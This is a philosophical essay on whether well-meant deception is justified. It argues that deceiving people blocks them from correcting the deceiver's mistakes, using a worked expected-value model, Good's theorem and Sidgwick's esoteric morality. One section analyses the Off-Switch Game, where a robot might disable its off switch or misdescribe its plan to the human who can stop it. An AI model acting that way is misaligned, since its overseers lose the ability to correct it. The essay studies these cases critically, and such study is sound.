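Deutsch uses "means of correcting mistakes" to refer to institutions and habits as much as formal rights. In the interview he discusses the old fear that under democracy 51 per cent of the people would vote to take the property of the other 49. He agrees that this happens if you simply impose voting on a society that has no other institutions, but thinks it does not happen where voting is part of a larger system through which people criticise and correct decisions. In the Nautilus essay he says that traditions such as a free press and parliamentary procedure last because people keep criticising and improving them,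 not because people defer to them.

Morality seems to involve more than protecting people's means of correcting mistakes. A man who torments his dog in private does something terrible even if he damages nobody's means of correction. Correction also isn't always more important than getting things right the first time. Deutsch accepts in the Nautilus essay that a mistake in surgery or in battle can kill, and says that we should make our mistakes in theory or in the laboratory whenever we can. This is good advice, but it shows that some mistakes are too serious to leave for later correction.

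A more modest version of the principle seems right. Any policy may turn out to be a mistake, including the ones we feel sure of, so a policy that damages our means of finding this out needs a stronger justification than one that doesn't. By carrying out her policy of keeping Martin calm, Anna gave up her best chance of learning that it was bad for him. She did no damage to the country's newspapers or courts, but she was never going to learn about his job offer from them.

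### Whether ordinary people can criticise experts

At the front of his book, Popper quotes the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but all are able to judge it. Shearmur, who admires the book, doubts that everyone can judge, because ordinary citizens may be unable to understand the best theories, let alone assess them. He gives the example of demography, where people's past choices limit what a society can do now in ways they didn't foresee, and a good immigration policy may rest on technical points and offend many people's intuitions. He thinks an open society needs some critical deference to expert judgement, and admits that Popper would not have welcomed the suggestion.

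Shearmur also worries that even when citizens have something useful to say, modern democracies may not have any good way of turning it into criticism that a government can use. He thinks social media have made this harder.

People can often report what a policy has done to them even when they cannot assess the theory behind it. A farmer who knows no hydrology can still say that his house floods. Similarly, Martin could not have checked Anna's view of the market, but her mistake was about something else. So even if the public cannot judge expert decisions, it doesn't follow that little is lost by misleading them about those decisions. Someone who favours well-meant deception might draw that conclusion, though Shearmur does not.

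Deutsch discusses the same problem in the Nautilus essay, using the example of a patient whose physician recommends a treatment. He thinks the patient should ask whether the idea has survived serious attempts to find errors in it, not whether he or the physician is more likely to be right. This is hard to do, because most patients can't tell how well researchers have tested a drug. But Deutsch also says that if the patient suspects the physician has overlooked something unusual about his case, it would be irrational to defer to her, however much she knows. This advice is easier to follow, since the patient often knows what is unusual about his own life and the physician often doesn't.

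Shearmur's own proposals also count against deception, because they can't work if experts deceive the people who question them. He wants experts to explain clearly any claims that affect the public, and to answer questions about them. He also wants somebody to help citizens express their concerns in a form that officials can respond to. People who have to defer to experts depend more on the experts' honesty than people who can check for themselves.

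Part of the objection remains, because informed people do sometimes overturn a right decision, and that is still a reason against telling them the truth. But Shearmur fears that piecemeal reform may respond too readily to demands that people would drop if they were better informed, and deceiving people leaves them less informed.

### Small lies and large reforms

Popper relies on a distinction between piecemeal and Utopian reform. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the distinction is hard to maintain if politics is modelled on engineering, as it is in Popper's book. Engineers look for the best means to an end. Politicians and voters also have to choose the ends, and because Popper separates facts strictly from decisions, he has no satisfactory account of how anyone could choose them rationally.

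Alexander calls the distinction a false dichotomy because it leaves out everything between fixing a single problem and rebuilding the whole of society. Many problems are connected, so that solving one makes another worse, and a sensible reformer would consider them together. Someone who accepts only small improvements may also get stuck, like a walker in fog who always goes upwards and ends up on a minor summit, unable to reach a higher one without first going down.

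Shearmur points out that piecemeal reforms need not be small, which weakens these objections, because they assume that "piecemeal" means "small". Popper cares whether we can learn that a reform is going wrong and then change it. On this reading, a national health service could be a piecemeal reform if patients can complain about it and parliament can amend it. The distinction is still blurred, because some reforms are easier to correct than others and none is perfectly easy, but the case against deception depends only on a difference of degree.

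Shearmur's reading also guards against misusing Popper to defend a single well-meant lie as piecemeal reform. A doctor could falsely tell one patient that he is recovering, see how he gets on, and adjust her practice with the next patient. This experiment is small, but the lie deprives her of the patient's own objections, one of her main ways of finding mistakes. A big reform that everyone can see may therefore be much easier to correct than a small lie.

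Cornelissen's point about ends is harder to answer. Popper's dictator knows what he wants to achieve and lacks only information about whether he is achieving it. Anna lacked that information too, but she may also have wanted the wrong thing for Martin. If he had told her so, he would have been objecting to her aim rather than reporting a problem with how she pursued it, and it is not clear where such an objection fits in Popper's comparison with engineering. The argument from error therefore needs a broader idea of criticism, in which the people affected by a decision can dispute its aim as well as report its results.

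## How a deception blocks correction

A deception can keep people from noticing a mistake as well as from reporting it, and it can make the deceiver less willing to correct it. A ruler who frightens his people mostly stops them from reporting his mistakes. Farmers he has moved into houses that flood still know what is wrong and who moved them there.

### What the deceived person can report

Suppose a head teacher decides that a girl called Leila isn't ready for the advanced maths class. To spare Leila the discouragement, she tells the parents that the class is full. The parents know that Leila had a fever when she took the placement test, and they would have said so if they had known that the school was judging her ability. But they think the only problem is a lack of places. They may complain about that, but they have no reason to mention the fever, so the head doesn't find out that she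 may have misjudged Leila.

Leila's parents say nothing useful because they don't know anyone made a decision about her. Other deceived people do report back, but they repeat what the deceiver told them. In Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, the computer scientist Eytan Adar describes a robot that arm-wrestles patients to help them regain the use of an arm. A patient who moved his arm ten degrees yesterday may manage ten again today, but the robot reports only nine. He thinks he can do better, tries harder and gets to eleven.

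This may well help him, but suppose he has an inflamed shoulder and should rest it. He tells his therapist that the arm is a bit worse than yesterday, and she can't tell whether he felt something in the shoulder or is only repeating the robot's figure. If the robot keeps the true measurements, she can check how far the arm moved, but she has no separate record of how it felt.

A doctor may falsely tell a dying man that his treatment is working. If she then asks whether he wants to continue it, he will probably say yes, because he thinks it will cure him. She may write in his notes that he wants the treatment, though he has told her only that he wants to get better.

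### Blaming the wrong cause

According to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, the hardware in the first electronic telephone switching systems, in the 1960s, occasionally misdialled. The engineers could have disconnected the caller or played an error message, but they decided it would be less obtrusive to let the call go through to the wrong number. Adar, who wrote *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013) with Tan and Teevan, says most callers assumed they had dialled the wrong number themselves, hung up and tried again. The paper discusses deceptions that benefit users as well as developers, and Pacific Standard quotes its remark that this one preserved "the illusion of an infallible phone system".

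Suppose one exchange had sent every tenth call for the local hospital to a bakery. Callers who heard an error message would soon have complained to the telephone company, but callers who thought they had misdialed would have had no reason to. The engineers may have had other ways to count the faults, and most callers lost only a minute. But the engineers could have been wrong to judge a wrong number the least obtrusive kind of failure. A stranger whose phone rang at three in the morning might have disagreed, but he would have blamed the caller. Gizmodo's *In the ’60s, your “wrong number” was likely the phone company’s error* says it is impossible to know how many wrong numbers were the company's fault.

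Misplaced blame can also lead people to try to fix something that works. Pacific Standard reports that when Netflix's servers failed, the service replaced its personal recommendations with a list of popular films. A viewer who disliked the list might have concluded that Netflix's recommendations didn't fit her taste and rated more films to improve them.

### Protecting the deception

A deceiver's mistake can last because the deceived person cannot point it out. The deceiver could still ask someone else, but this is often risky, especially with the people who know the deceived person best. Suppose a swimming coach learns on Saturday that the judges have disqualified Ines from that morning's race. She swims again on Sunday, so he lets her go on thinking she came second, though he isn't sure she would want this. Her mother, her training partner and her previous coach would all have a good idea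 of what she would want, but any of them might tell her about the disqualification. He could describe the case to a coach from another club without naming her, but that coach has never seen how Ines takes a loss.

Some deceptions also need further lies to protect them. Suppose a family's old dog dies, and the parents tell their six-year-old that it has gone to live on a farm. She asks to visit, so they say the farm is in Scotland. She writes to the dog, and her father writes the replies. Her grandmother thinks the girl would cope well with the truth, but the parents persuade the grandmother to play along. A year later the parents may agree with her, but telling the truth would now mean explaining the letters too.

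Each new lie makes the first one harder to admit. It also gives the parents a motive to keep believing they were right about the dog, because if they were wrong, they forged letters from it for a year without good reason.

### What an informed person's objection is worth

A simple model shows when a deceiver loses more by blocking correction than she gains by preventing mistaken objections. The model is an illustration devised for this argument, and its numbers are invented.

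Suppose Anna plans for Martin to leave his pension where it is and retire in June. The plan is wrong with probability p. Compared with dropping the plan, carrying it out gains Martin G if it is right and loses him L if it is wrong. If he knew the facts, he would stop a wrong plan with probability c, the catch rate, and a right one with probability f, the false veto rate.

If Anna deceives him, the plan always goes ahead, and on average it is worth:

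(1 − p)G − pL

If she tells him, he stops some right plans and some wrong ones, so on average it is worth:

(1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − c)L

Telling is better when the average loss Martin prevents by stopping wrong plans, pcL, is greater than the average gain he gives up by stopping right ones, (1 − p)fG.

Suppose G is £10,000, L is £50,000, c is 0.6 and f is 0.2, so that Martin would stop six in ten wrong plans and two in ten right ones. The two options are then equally good when p is 0.0625, meaning Anna is wrong one time in sixteen.

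| Anna's error rate | Average value of deceiving | Average value of telling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.80 | 7.44 |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 5.20 |

In this example, three-quarters of Martin's objections are mistaken when Anna's error rate is 10 per cent. It is still better to let him object, because a wrong plan loses five times as much as a right one gains. If a wrong plan lost him only 10, telling him would be better only once Anna was wrong more than a quarter of the time. If it lost him 500, that threshold would fall to about one time in 150.

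Suppose Anna thinks her error rate is 2 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. She deceives Martin and expects the plan to be worth 8.8 on average. In fact it is worth 4.0, and telling him would have been worth 5.2. She is unlikely to find this out. Suppose she has deceived fifty clients and was wrong about five of them, but four of the five blamed the market or the price of heating. She has therefore heard of only one mistake in fifty, or 2 per cent, so her estimate fits everything she knows.

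An adviser could make the opposite mistake, thinking her error rate is 10 per cent when it is 2 per cent. She would tell her clients the truth, and this would lead to an average loss of 1.36 per client, slightly more than the 1.2 from Anna's mistake. But this adviser hears her clients' objections. She can look into them, notice that nearly all are unfounded, and become more confident, so her mistake is likely to be corrected sooner than Anna's.

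The model leaves out autonomy, trust and the distress that the truth may cause. If hearing about his fund would harm Martin by a further 2 through lost sleep and worry, the break-even error rate would double to 12.5 per cent. On these numbers, an adviser who was wrong 10 per cent of the time would do better to deceive him.

It also assumes that the plan could still go ahead after Martin learned the truth, but sometimes the whole plan is to keep the truth from someone. The police officers in Stokke's example can only ask the widow beforehand how much she wants to know, because once they tell her how her husband died, she can no longer decide whether to hear it.

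### When the argument has no force

The argument doesn't apply when the deceived person almost certainly wouldn't have caught the mistake anyway. Pacific Standard describes a bus stop outside the Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf where no bus ever stops. Patients with dementia sometimes wander off to look for their old homes. They see the sign and sit down to wait, and after a while somebody gently invites them back inside. A patient who can't find her way around the city probably has no good objection to the staff's view that she shouldn't go into the city alone.

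The patient may still know something useful about why she left. Perhaps her room is cold, or another patient shouts at her. If the staff simply collect her from the bench every afternoon, they may never ask. She can be very unlikely to catch a mistake in one of their judgements but quite likely to catch a mistake in another.

There may also be no time to act on a correction. Suppose a mountain guide's client freezes in fear on a ledge with a storm coming. She tells him the hut is five minutes away, though it is forty. Even if he knew the true distance and had a good objection, they would still have to take the same route, because there is only one way down. Once they reach the hut, she has no reason to keep up the deception. If she admits it, he may tell her that he nearly gave up after ten minutes because there was still no hut, and she can handle the next client differently.

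The catch rate measures what Martin would do if he knew the facts. Anna's ten-year chart hides those facts, so she cannot defend herself by pointing out that he has never caught a mistake while looking at it. She could fairly argue that, even if he knew the facts, he would object just as often to right plans as to wrong ones. She could then learn nothing from his objections, and giving him the power to stop her would help only if her plans did more harm than good on average.

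### Good's theorem on free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. Torsell explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson had anticipated Good's argument in a 1931 article.

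The proof relies on the fact that someone who looks at the evidence before choosing can still do whatever she would have done without looking. If she finds evidence that makes another choice better, she can switch. She therefore does at least as well, on average over everything she might find, as she would have without looking.

This seems to conflict with the model, in which telling Martin was worse than deceiving him when Anna was wrong only 2 per cent of the time. But telling him let him stop the plan as well as comment on it. Suppose instead that he can only object and Anna makes the final decision.

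If her error rate is 10 per cent, he objects to 24 plans in every hundred, of which 6 are wrong and 18 are right. A plan he objects to is therefore wrong a quarter of the time. Going ahead with it would be worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −5, so she should drop it. If her error rate is 2 per cent, he objects to about 21 plans in a hundred, and only about one of those is wrong. Going ahead is then worth about 6.5, so she should do so despite his objection. By listening before she decides, she gets an average of 5.2 in the first case and 8.8 in the second, each equal to the better of the two figures in the table.

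So at an error rate of 2 per cent, the only disadvantage of telling Martin is that he could stop the plan. If Anna could hear his opinion and remain free to ignore it, she would gain nothing by deceiving him.

Good's theorem calculates expected utility from the reasoner's own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that she will do well if those probabilities are badly wrong. If Anna thought her error rate was 2 per cent when it was 10, she would hear Martin's objection and wrongly dismiss it. But she could later check whether the objections she had dismissed were sound. If her estimate were right, about one in seventeen would be. In fact about one in four would be, and after checking twenty or thirty she would have good reason to revise her estimate.

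The theorem also depends on strong assumptions, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three. The reasoner's choice must not change how likely the relevant facts are (act-state independence). She must be dynamically consistent, meaning that after learning something, she will choose as she now plans to choose if she learns it. And her starting probabilities must satisfy some technical conditions, such as adding up to one.

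Good also assumed that the reasoner becomes certain of the evidence she receives. People's reports about themselves rarely justify that certainty. Martin, for example, might wrongly say that he wouldn't panic. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to reasoners who update on uncertain evidence. Anna can therefore benefit from Martin's opinion without treating it as certain, provided she gives it the right weight.

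The most serious difficulty is that Anna can't get Martin's opinion without telling him about the fall in his fund, and he may then go home and sell everything. Information can do harm when getting it changes how other people behave. If everyone knows you have learned who will win a race, nobody will bet with you. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* notes that Good's guarantee fails in strategic settings where actions change the odds, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes further and calls his general conclusion "clearly false".

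This limits how far Good's theorem supports the argument from error. The theorem gives Anna a reason to consult Martin whenever she can do so without causing the panic she fears. When she can't, she has to weigh the value of his opinion against the harm he may do if he learns the truth, which is the comparison the model makes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper in AI research, models a robot that can leave a human able to stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth some uncertain amount U to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

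Suppose the human is perfectly rational, so that she lets the robot act exactly when the action is good for her. Waiting for her decision is then never worse for the robot than its other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning exactly parallels the theorem about free information, because the human's decision shows the robot whether the action is good or bad for her.

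A perfectly rational Martin would stop all of Anna's mistaken plans and none of her good ones, so his catch rate would be one and his false veto rate zero. If Anna is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a plan is worth 9.0 on average when he can stop it and 4.0 when she goes ahead without him.

The result changes if the robot is certain about what the human wants. It can then learn nothing from her decision, and waiting for it is best only if she never makes a mistake. A deceiver who feels sure of her plan reasons in a similar way. She thinks that because her plan is right, anyone who objects to it must be wrong, and letting them object can only do harm. A fallibilist would say that the deceiver is not entitled to this certainty.

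People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer to them. Their example is a self-driving car taking a small child to preschool with no other passengers. The car should not offer the child a way to turn it off, because it is clear what the car should do, and a child that young could hardly understand a problem if there were one.

To study such cases, they let the human make random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then:

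σ² × R − |μ| × Pr(C)

R measures how much the chance that the human lets the robot act rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. If she pressed the switch at random, R would be zero and the robot would only lose by waiting for her decision. So the robot has the most to gain from waiting when it is very unsure what she wants and her decisions depend closely on what is good for her.

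*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises these assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes as typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes remains.

Too much doubt is also a problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, because overconfidence makes it hard to correct and underconfidence makes it ineffective. Similarly, Anna would not benefit from assuming that she is wrong half the time. She needs an accurate estimate of her error rate, which is hard to get while she is deceiving the people who could point out her errors.

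The game also makes simplifying assumptions that matter for deception. It assumes that the robot's only goal is the human's good, that the human has fairly consistent preferences, that there is only one decision, and that her choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. Similarly, a therapist who deceives her patient loses less if she can check her own judgement in some other way, such as from the therapy robot's record of the patient's true movements.

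Most importantly, the robot that waits in the basic game also tells the human what it is going to do. If it misdescribed its plan while waiting for her approval, the off switch would still work, but she would be judging the description, so the robot would learn little about whether the plan was good from her decision. Martin's power to dismiss Anna has the same weakness.

### Telling, withholding, overriding and deceiving

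Instead of telling Martin everything or deceiving him, Anna could openly withhold the figures. Someone with more power than Anna could openly override him by telling him the truth and stopping him from acting on it. These options leave him with different chances to correct a mistake.

| Option | What the person knows | Can they stop a mistake beforehand? | Can they get it corrected afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
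| Telling | The decision and the reasons for it | Yes, if the choice is theirs | Yes |
| Open withholding | That something is missing | Sometimes, by asking questions or going elsewhere | Sometimes, once they learn what it was |
| Openly overriding | The decision and the reasons for it | Only by persuading whoever decides | Yes, by complaint or appeal |
| Deceiving | Neither the decision nor that anything is missing | No | Only if they discover the deception |

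Open withholding usually keeps part of the catch rate. Martin might reply that he has to answer his employer by the end of the month, and ask whether the missing figures should affect his answer. This would alert Anna to the job offer before she had revealed anything about the fund. But open withholding can produce more false vetoes than telling does. If Martin knows only that Anna is hiding something, he may imagine that he has lost half his pension and sell it that afternoon. Open withholding works better if they agree in advance on what she will keep from him, because her silence is then less alarming.

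Openly overriding someone leaves much more room for correction than deceiving them does, though it can seem worse because it is more obviously high-handed. Suppose the trustees of Martin's pension scheme also fear that members will panic. They freeze all withdrawals until September and tell members by letter that the fund has lost a fifth of its value. The freeze stops Martin from selling in a panic, which is the harm Anna was worried about. But he now knows about the fall, and he can accept his employer's offer or ring the trustees to tell them the freeze will cause him a problem they hadn't thought of.

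The worry about false vetoes is therefore often a better argument for openly overriding people than for deceiving them. If the trustees listen to objections and then decide for themselves, Good's theorem applies, and they can ignore objections that seem mistaken. If they refuse to listen, their first decision will be no better than a deceiver's, but the members will still know whom to blame and can complain to a regulator.

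Overriding is not always possible. Anna cannot freeze Martin's pension, and a woman cannot forbid her roommate to call an ex. Overriding also doesn't help when knowing the truth is itself harmful, as when the news would leave someone too frightened to eat or sleep. In such cases the choice may be between telling the truth, openly withholding it and deceiving, and the deceiver has to decide how much she trusts her prediction of what the other person would do with the truth.

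## The defence of well-meant deception, and the replies

A deceiver can admit that she may be wrong and still think deceiving is her best choice. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of this position in *The Methods of Ethics*. He held that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, a view philosophers now call esoteric morality.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

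Some lies can be justified without a secret doctrine. Sidgwick thinks a utilitarian might rightly lie to a neighbour who asks how they voted in a secret ballot, and might want everyone else to do the same. If people then stopped believing what anyone said about their vote, that would only help keep the ballot secret.

A more troubling liar thinks her lie does good only because few people will copy it. Sidgwick thinks she can be right, just as a single traveller can safely cross a bridge that a marching army might break. He admits that she may misjudge how many others will follow her, and that this could do serious harm. But he says the same is true "of many other Utilitarian deductions", so he doesn't treat it as a special objection.

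Sidgwick concludes that secrecy can make it right to do "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". He knew that most people would reject this, and he thought their rejection useful, because people already tend to hide their wrongdoing and the public cannot disapprove of acts it never hears about. He says the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient "should itself be kept esoteric", although he published it himself. Cholbi (2020), in *What’s Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if its own truth would give some people sufficient reason not to embrace it. Mill would also have objected that if only an enlightened few may know a doctrine, only those few can criticise it.

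Sidgwick also discusses lies that benefit the hearer. Most people, he says, would lie to an invalid if that were the only way to conceal news that might cause a dangerous shock, and nobody hesitates to tell children fictions about things they are better off not knowing. Once we allow any such lie, he sees no way to decide which ones are right except by weighing the gain from each against the damage to people's confidence in one another. Elsewhere he adds the damage to the liar's habits of truthfulness. Like Mill, he leaves out the damage to the liar's chances of learning that she is wrong.

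Sidgwick expects the doctrine to apply very rarely, and he compares lying with celibacy to explain why. A society can safely let people stay single, because most people will want to marry even if everyone agrees that they needn't. But the feeling against lying would fade if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. A secret liar therefore depends on other people holding a belief that she has given up, and Sidgwick thinks a conscientious person could seldom feel sure that her example would do no harm. He also observes that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for somebody's convenience.

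### A pardon that nobody may hear about

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick with cases of their own in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In one case, a soldier admits to deserting in battle, which carries a fixed penalty of life in prison. He begs the general to think of his two small children. Hardly anyone knows what he did, so the general gives him duties behind the lines, forbids him to speak of it and orders his officers to destroy the records. If soldiers learned that young fathers can desert and go free, the army would fight worse. Since they won't learn it, the children keep their father and the army is not harmed.

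Some philosophers would rule this out from the start. John Rawls and Bernard Gert hold that moral rules must be public, so that everyone they govern can know them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this settles by definition something that needs an argument. The general wants to know what to do, and being told that "moral" covers only public rules doesn't help him. Brad Hooker objected that such paternalistic duplicity would be wrong even if it did the most good. His *Publicity in morality* (2010) answers de Lazari-Radek and Singer's criticism of his view that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement.

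The general has a reason to worry no matter who wins that dispute. Suppose the soldier's old sergeant knows that the soldier ran away once before and talked two younger men into going with him. The general has just posted the soldier to a depot full of new recruits. The sergeant would have objected, but he doesn't know about this desertion or the pardon.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of this. The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's doctrine "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In their account of what he had in mind, white officials debate how best to govern the local people. The officials can consult one another and the government at home, but not the people they are manipulating. They will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone, and their plans may go badly wrong for lack of the discussion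 that openness would have allowed. For this and other reasons, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that consequentialists should be open in most cases, though not in every case.

### Error as one cost among others

According to the expected-value defence, Anna can account for the argument from error when she compares deceiving Martin with telling him the truth, as in the simple model of his pension. She includes the outcomes in which she has misjudged him, and subtracts something for losing the objection he might have raised had he known. If deceiving him still has the higher expected value, a critic who raises the argument from error again is counting it twice.

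This is correct but incomplete. A fallibilist who refused to deceive anyone, whatever the stakes, would be acting as if telling the truth could never be a mistake.

It is less clear how much deception the calculation would allow in practice. De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient during a risky operation and use his organs to save four others. They accept that this would be right if the surgeon knew that the secret would hold and that he would never be tempted to do it again in a riskier case. But no real surgeon can know these things, and doctors have weaknesses. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think it is probably better to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider killing a patient who wants to live. Telling them anything else would encourage their professional tendency to arrogance.

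So even the defenders accept a rule in place of the calculation when the person calculating is likely to get it wrong. Whether well-meant deception needs a similar rule depends partly on how often deceivers misjudge the people they deceive, which psychologists have tried to measure.

### When the truth does lasting harm

Telling the truth may be a mistake, and it can't be undone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer describe advice from a Catholic textbook of medical ethics for when a feverish patient asks about her temperature and the truth might alarm her. The nurse may say that it is normal today, while silently adding that it is normal for someone in the patient's condition. She can correct this tomorrow, when the patient is stronger. If she gives the real figure and the patient panics, she can't take it back. When in doubt, it seems safer to deceive first, because one can still tell the truth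 later.

But only the nurse can reconsider the choice, and she will do so only if she has a reason to. Suppose the patient also ran a fever the last time she took this antibiotic, and her doctor had to stop it. The patient would mention this if she knew she had a fever now. Since she doesn't know, she has no reason to bring it up, and by tomorrow she may have had three more doses.

Openly postponing the question would also keep both choices open. The nurse could say she wants the doctor to go through the chart in the morning, and the patient might then ask whether it was the antibiotic again. Deceiving first has an advantage when even a hint of bad news would be dangerous and the patient is unlikely to know anything that matters. Sidgwick's invalid may be such a patient, but whoever lies to him has to be right about both the danger and what he knows.

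### The murderer at the door

The French writer Benjamin Constant rejected the claim that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. He argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Immanuel Kant defended the claim in a 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. He thought we have a duty to be truthful to everyone when we cannot avoid answering.

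Part of Kant's reply is that the liar may be wrong about the facts. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend has gone out, believing he is still inside. In fact your friend has slipped away without your noticing, and the murderer leaves and meets him in the street. Kant thought you could rightly be blamed for his death, because if you had told the truth as you knew it, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

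Kant warns that if you lie to a murderer about whether your friend is in your house, your friend may have slipped out, and the lie could send the murderer to him. This is not much of a reason to tell the truth, because your friend is far more likely to be where you left him. The argument from error doesn't help Kant either, because the murderer would use the truth to kill your friend, not to correct a mistake. Sidgwick remarks that if we may kill to defend ourselves and others, it seems strange if we may not lie when lying would defend us better.

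Your friend upstairs knows what is going on, so if the man at the door is really his brother, he can shout down and say so. Anna's deception left nobody who could correct her in this way.

You may still be wrong about who is at the door. A hospital receptionist might take an angry man for a patient's violent husband when he is in fact her brother, who knows which drugs she can't have. The receptionist can lie to him and then ask the patient, who will soon correct the mistake.

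People who merely judge badly are very different from people who are hostile, so a case for deceiving the hostile does not automatically cover them. When parents tell a small boy that his medicine is a sweet, they lose no medical advice, because he has none to give. But he does want to get well, and if his grandmother gave him one of the same sweets an hour ago, he will not think to mention it, and his parents may give him a second dose too soon.

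### When there is no time

An usher finds a fire backstage during a play. She tells the audience that a technical fault has ended the performance and asks them to leave by the left-hand stairs. If she shouted "fire", people might crush one another at the doors, and there is no time to discuss it with them.

She may well be right to lie. But the man in row F noticed smoke on the left-hand stairs ten minutes ago and took it for somebody's cigarette. If he knew about the fire, he could warn her in two seconds. Emergencies leave less time to correct mistakes, but they also make uncorrected mistakes more harmful.

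These deceptions are also brief, and the theatre's managers can explain once everyone is outside, as the mountain guide could at the hut. The managers can also discuss beforehand, with staff and the public, what ushers should say in a fire. An emergency can therefore excuse a brief deception that ends in an explanation. This excuse doesn't apply to Anna, who had weeks and never planned to explain.

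### Letting someone else do the checking

Psychologists sometimes have to mislead the people they study, because people who know what an experiment is about may behave differently. Codes of research ethics generally require that an ethics committee approve such a study in advance and that the researchers explain the deception afterwards, a step called debriefing.

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether failure makes students give up sooner, and plans to tell half of them, falsely, that they did badly on a reasoning test. The members of the ethics committee have no stake in her theory. They can ask whether she should recruit students during exams, and they can refuse permission. After the debriefing, one student may say that she withdrew her law school application during the break. The committee could hardly have foreseen that, but the psychologist can help her undo it and can change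 the procedure for next week's students.

This is a good answer to the argument from error, because it restores much of what the deception took away. But the committee would be much less effective without the debriefing. Its members know about experiments in general but nothing about this student, so they are in much the same position as Anna's colleague in the next office. They may also share the researcher's blind spots, as the officials shared one another's.

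Experiments are also an unusually favourable case. The students know that they are in a study, the deception lasts an hour, and the psychologist has to write down in advance what she will say. A family that hides a diagnosis from a grandfather has no committee to review its decision, and often intends never to tell him. Outside checking can justify a deception only if somebody does the checking, and it usually can't catch the mistakes that only the deceived person could notice unless somebody eventually tells him the truth.

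### Who checks the estimate?

Anna's calculation uses her own estimate of how often she is wrong. That estimate can be wrong too, and her deceptions hide the evidence against it, as with her fifty clients.

A defender may reply that Anna can allow for this by treating her error rate as uncertain. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 10 per cent. On the earlier figures, deceiving a client is then worth £6,400 on average, and telling him is worth £6,320. But by telling some of her clients, Anna can learn which rate is right. She can then deceive later clients if it is 2 per cent and tell them if it is 10 per cent, which is worth £7,000 per client on average. Compared with deceiving everyone, she loses £80 on each client she tells while learning and gains £600 on each one after that. If she needs fifty clients to find out, this costs her £4,000, which she recovers on the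 next seven.

So a deceiver who takes the calculation seriously has a reason to tell the truth for a while first. If an adviser told fifty clients the truth and found she had been wrong about only one of them, she could have some confidence in her judgement, and this reply would give her no strong reason to stop trusting it. She would still have to keep testing it, because markets and clients change and she would get little warning from people she was deceiving. A daughter who must decide once what to tell her dying father cannot run such a trial, so she has to rely on what other people have learned from similar cases.

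### Bok's publicity test

The philosopher Sissela Bok argues in *Lying* (1978) that liars judge their own lies poorly, overrating the good a lie will do and underrating the harm. The benefit is usually immediate, while the damage to trust and to the liar comes later and is easy to overlook. Liars also see the lie only from their own side, where it seems kind, and forget how they feel when they discover that someone has lied to them.

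Bok therefore asks whether a liar could defend her lie in open discussion among reasonable people, including those she would deceive. She can discuss the practice without announcing the particular lie, since announcing it would defeat its purpose. For example, a police force could ask the public whether it may use unmarked cars, and many drivers would agree.

Anna could describe her practice to a room full of people near retirement. Some might say they would rather not hear about a bad quarter, but somebody would probably ask what happens to a client who has a decision to make that month. Anna would then have learned what she should have asked Martin, without mentioning him.

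De Lazari-Radek and Singer's complaint about definitions has little force here, because Bok's test can check the liar's reasoning whatever the word "moral" covers. But it is a much weaker check if Anna only imagines the audience, because she then supplies both the questions and the answers. Bok saw this, so she wanted liars to consult real people when much was at stake. Even a real audience can judge only the practice, which was also the problem with Mill's public exception for the sick.

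Bok's test also conflicts with esoteric morality. The general's pardon fails the test, because the pardon would do harm once soldiers began to discuss whether generals should grant such pardons. If the pardon really was for the best, the test gives the wrong answer, as a defender of secrecy can fairly point out. But the general has only his own word, and that of one or two people he trusts, that his case is an exception. Bok gives a good reason to distrust any practice that deceivers would not dare to discuss with people like those they deceive. She leaves room for deceptions that such people would accept.

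### A mind that finds reasons for exceptions

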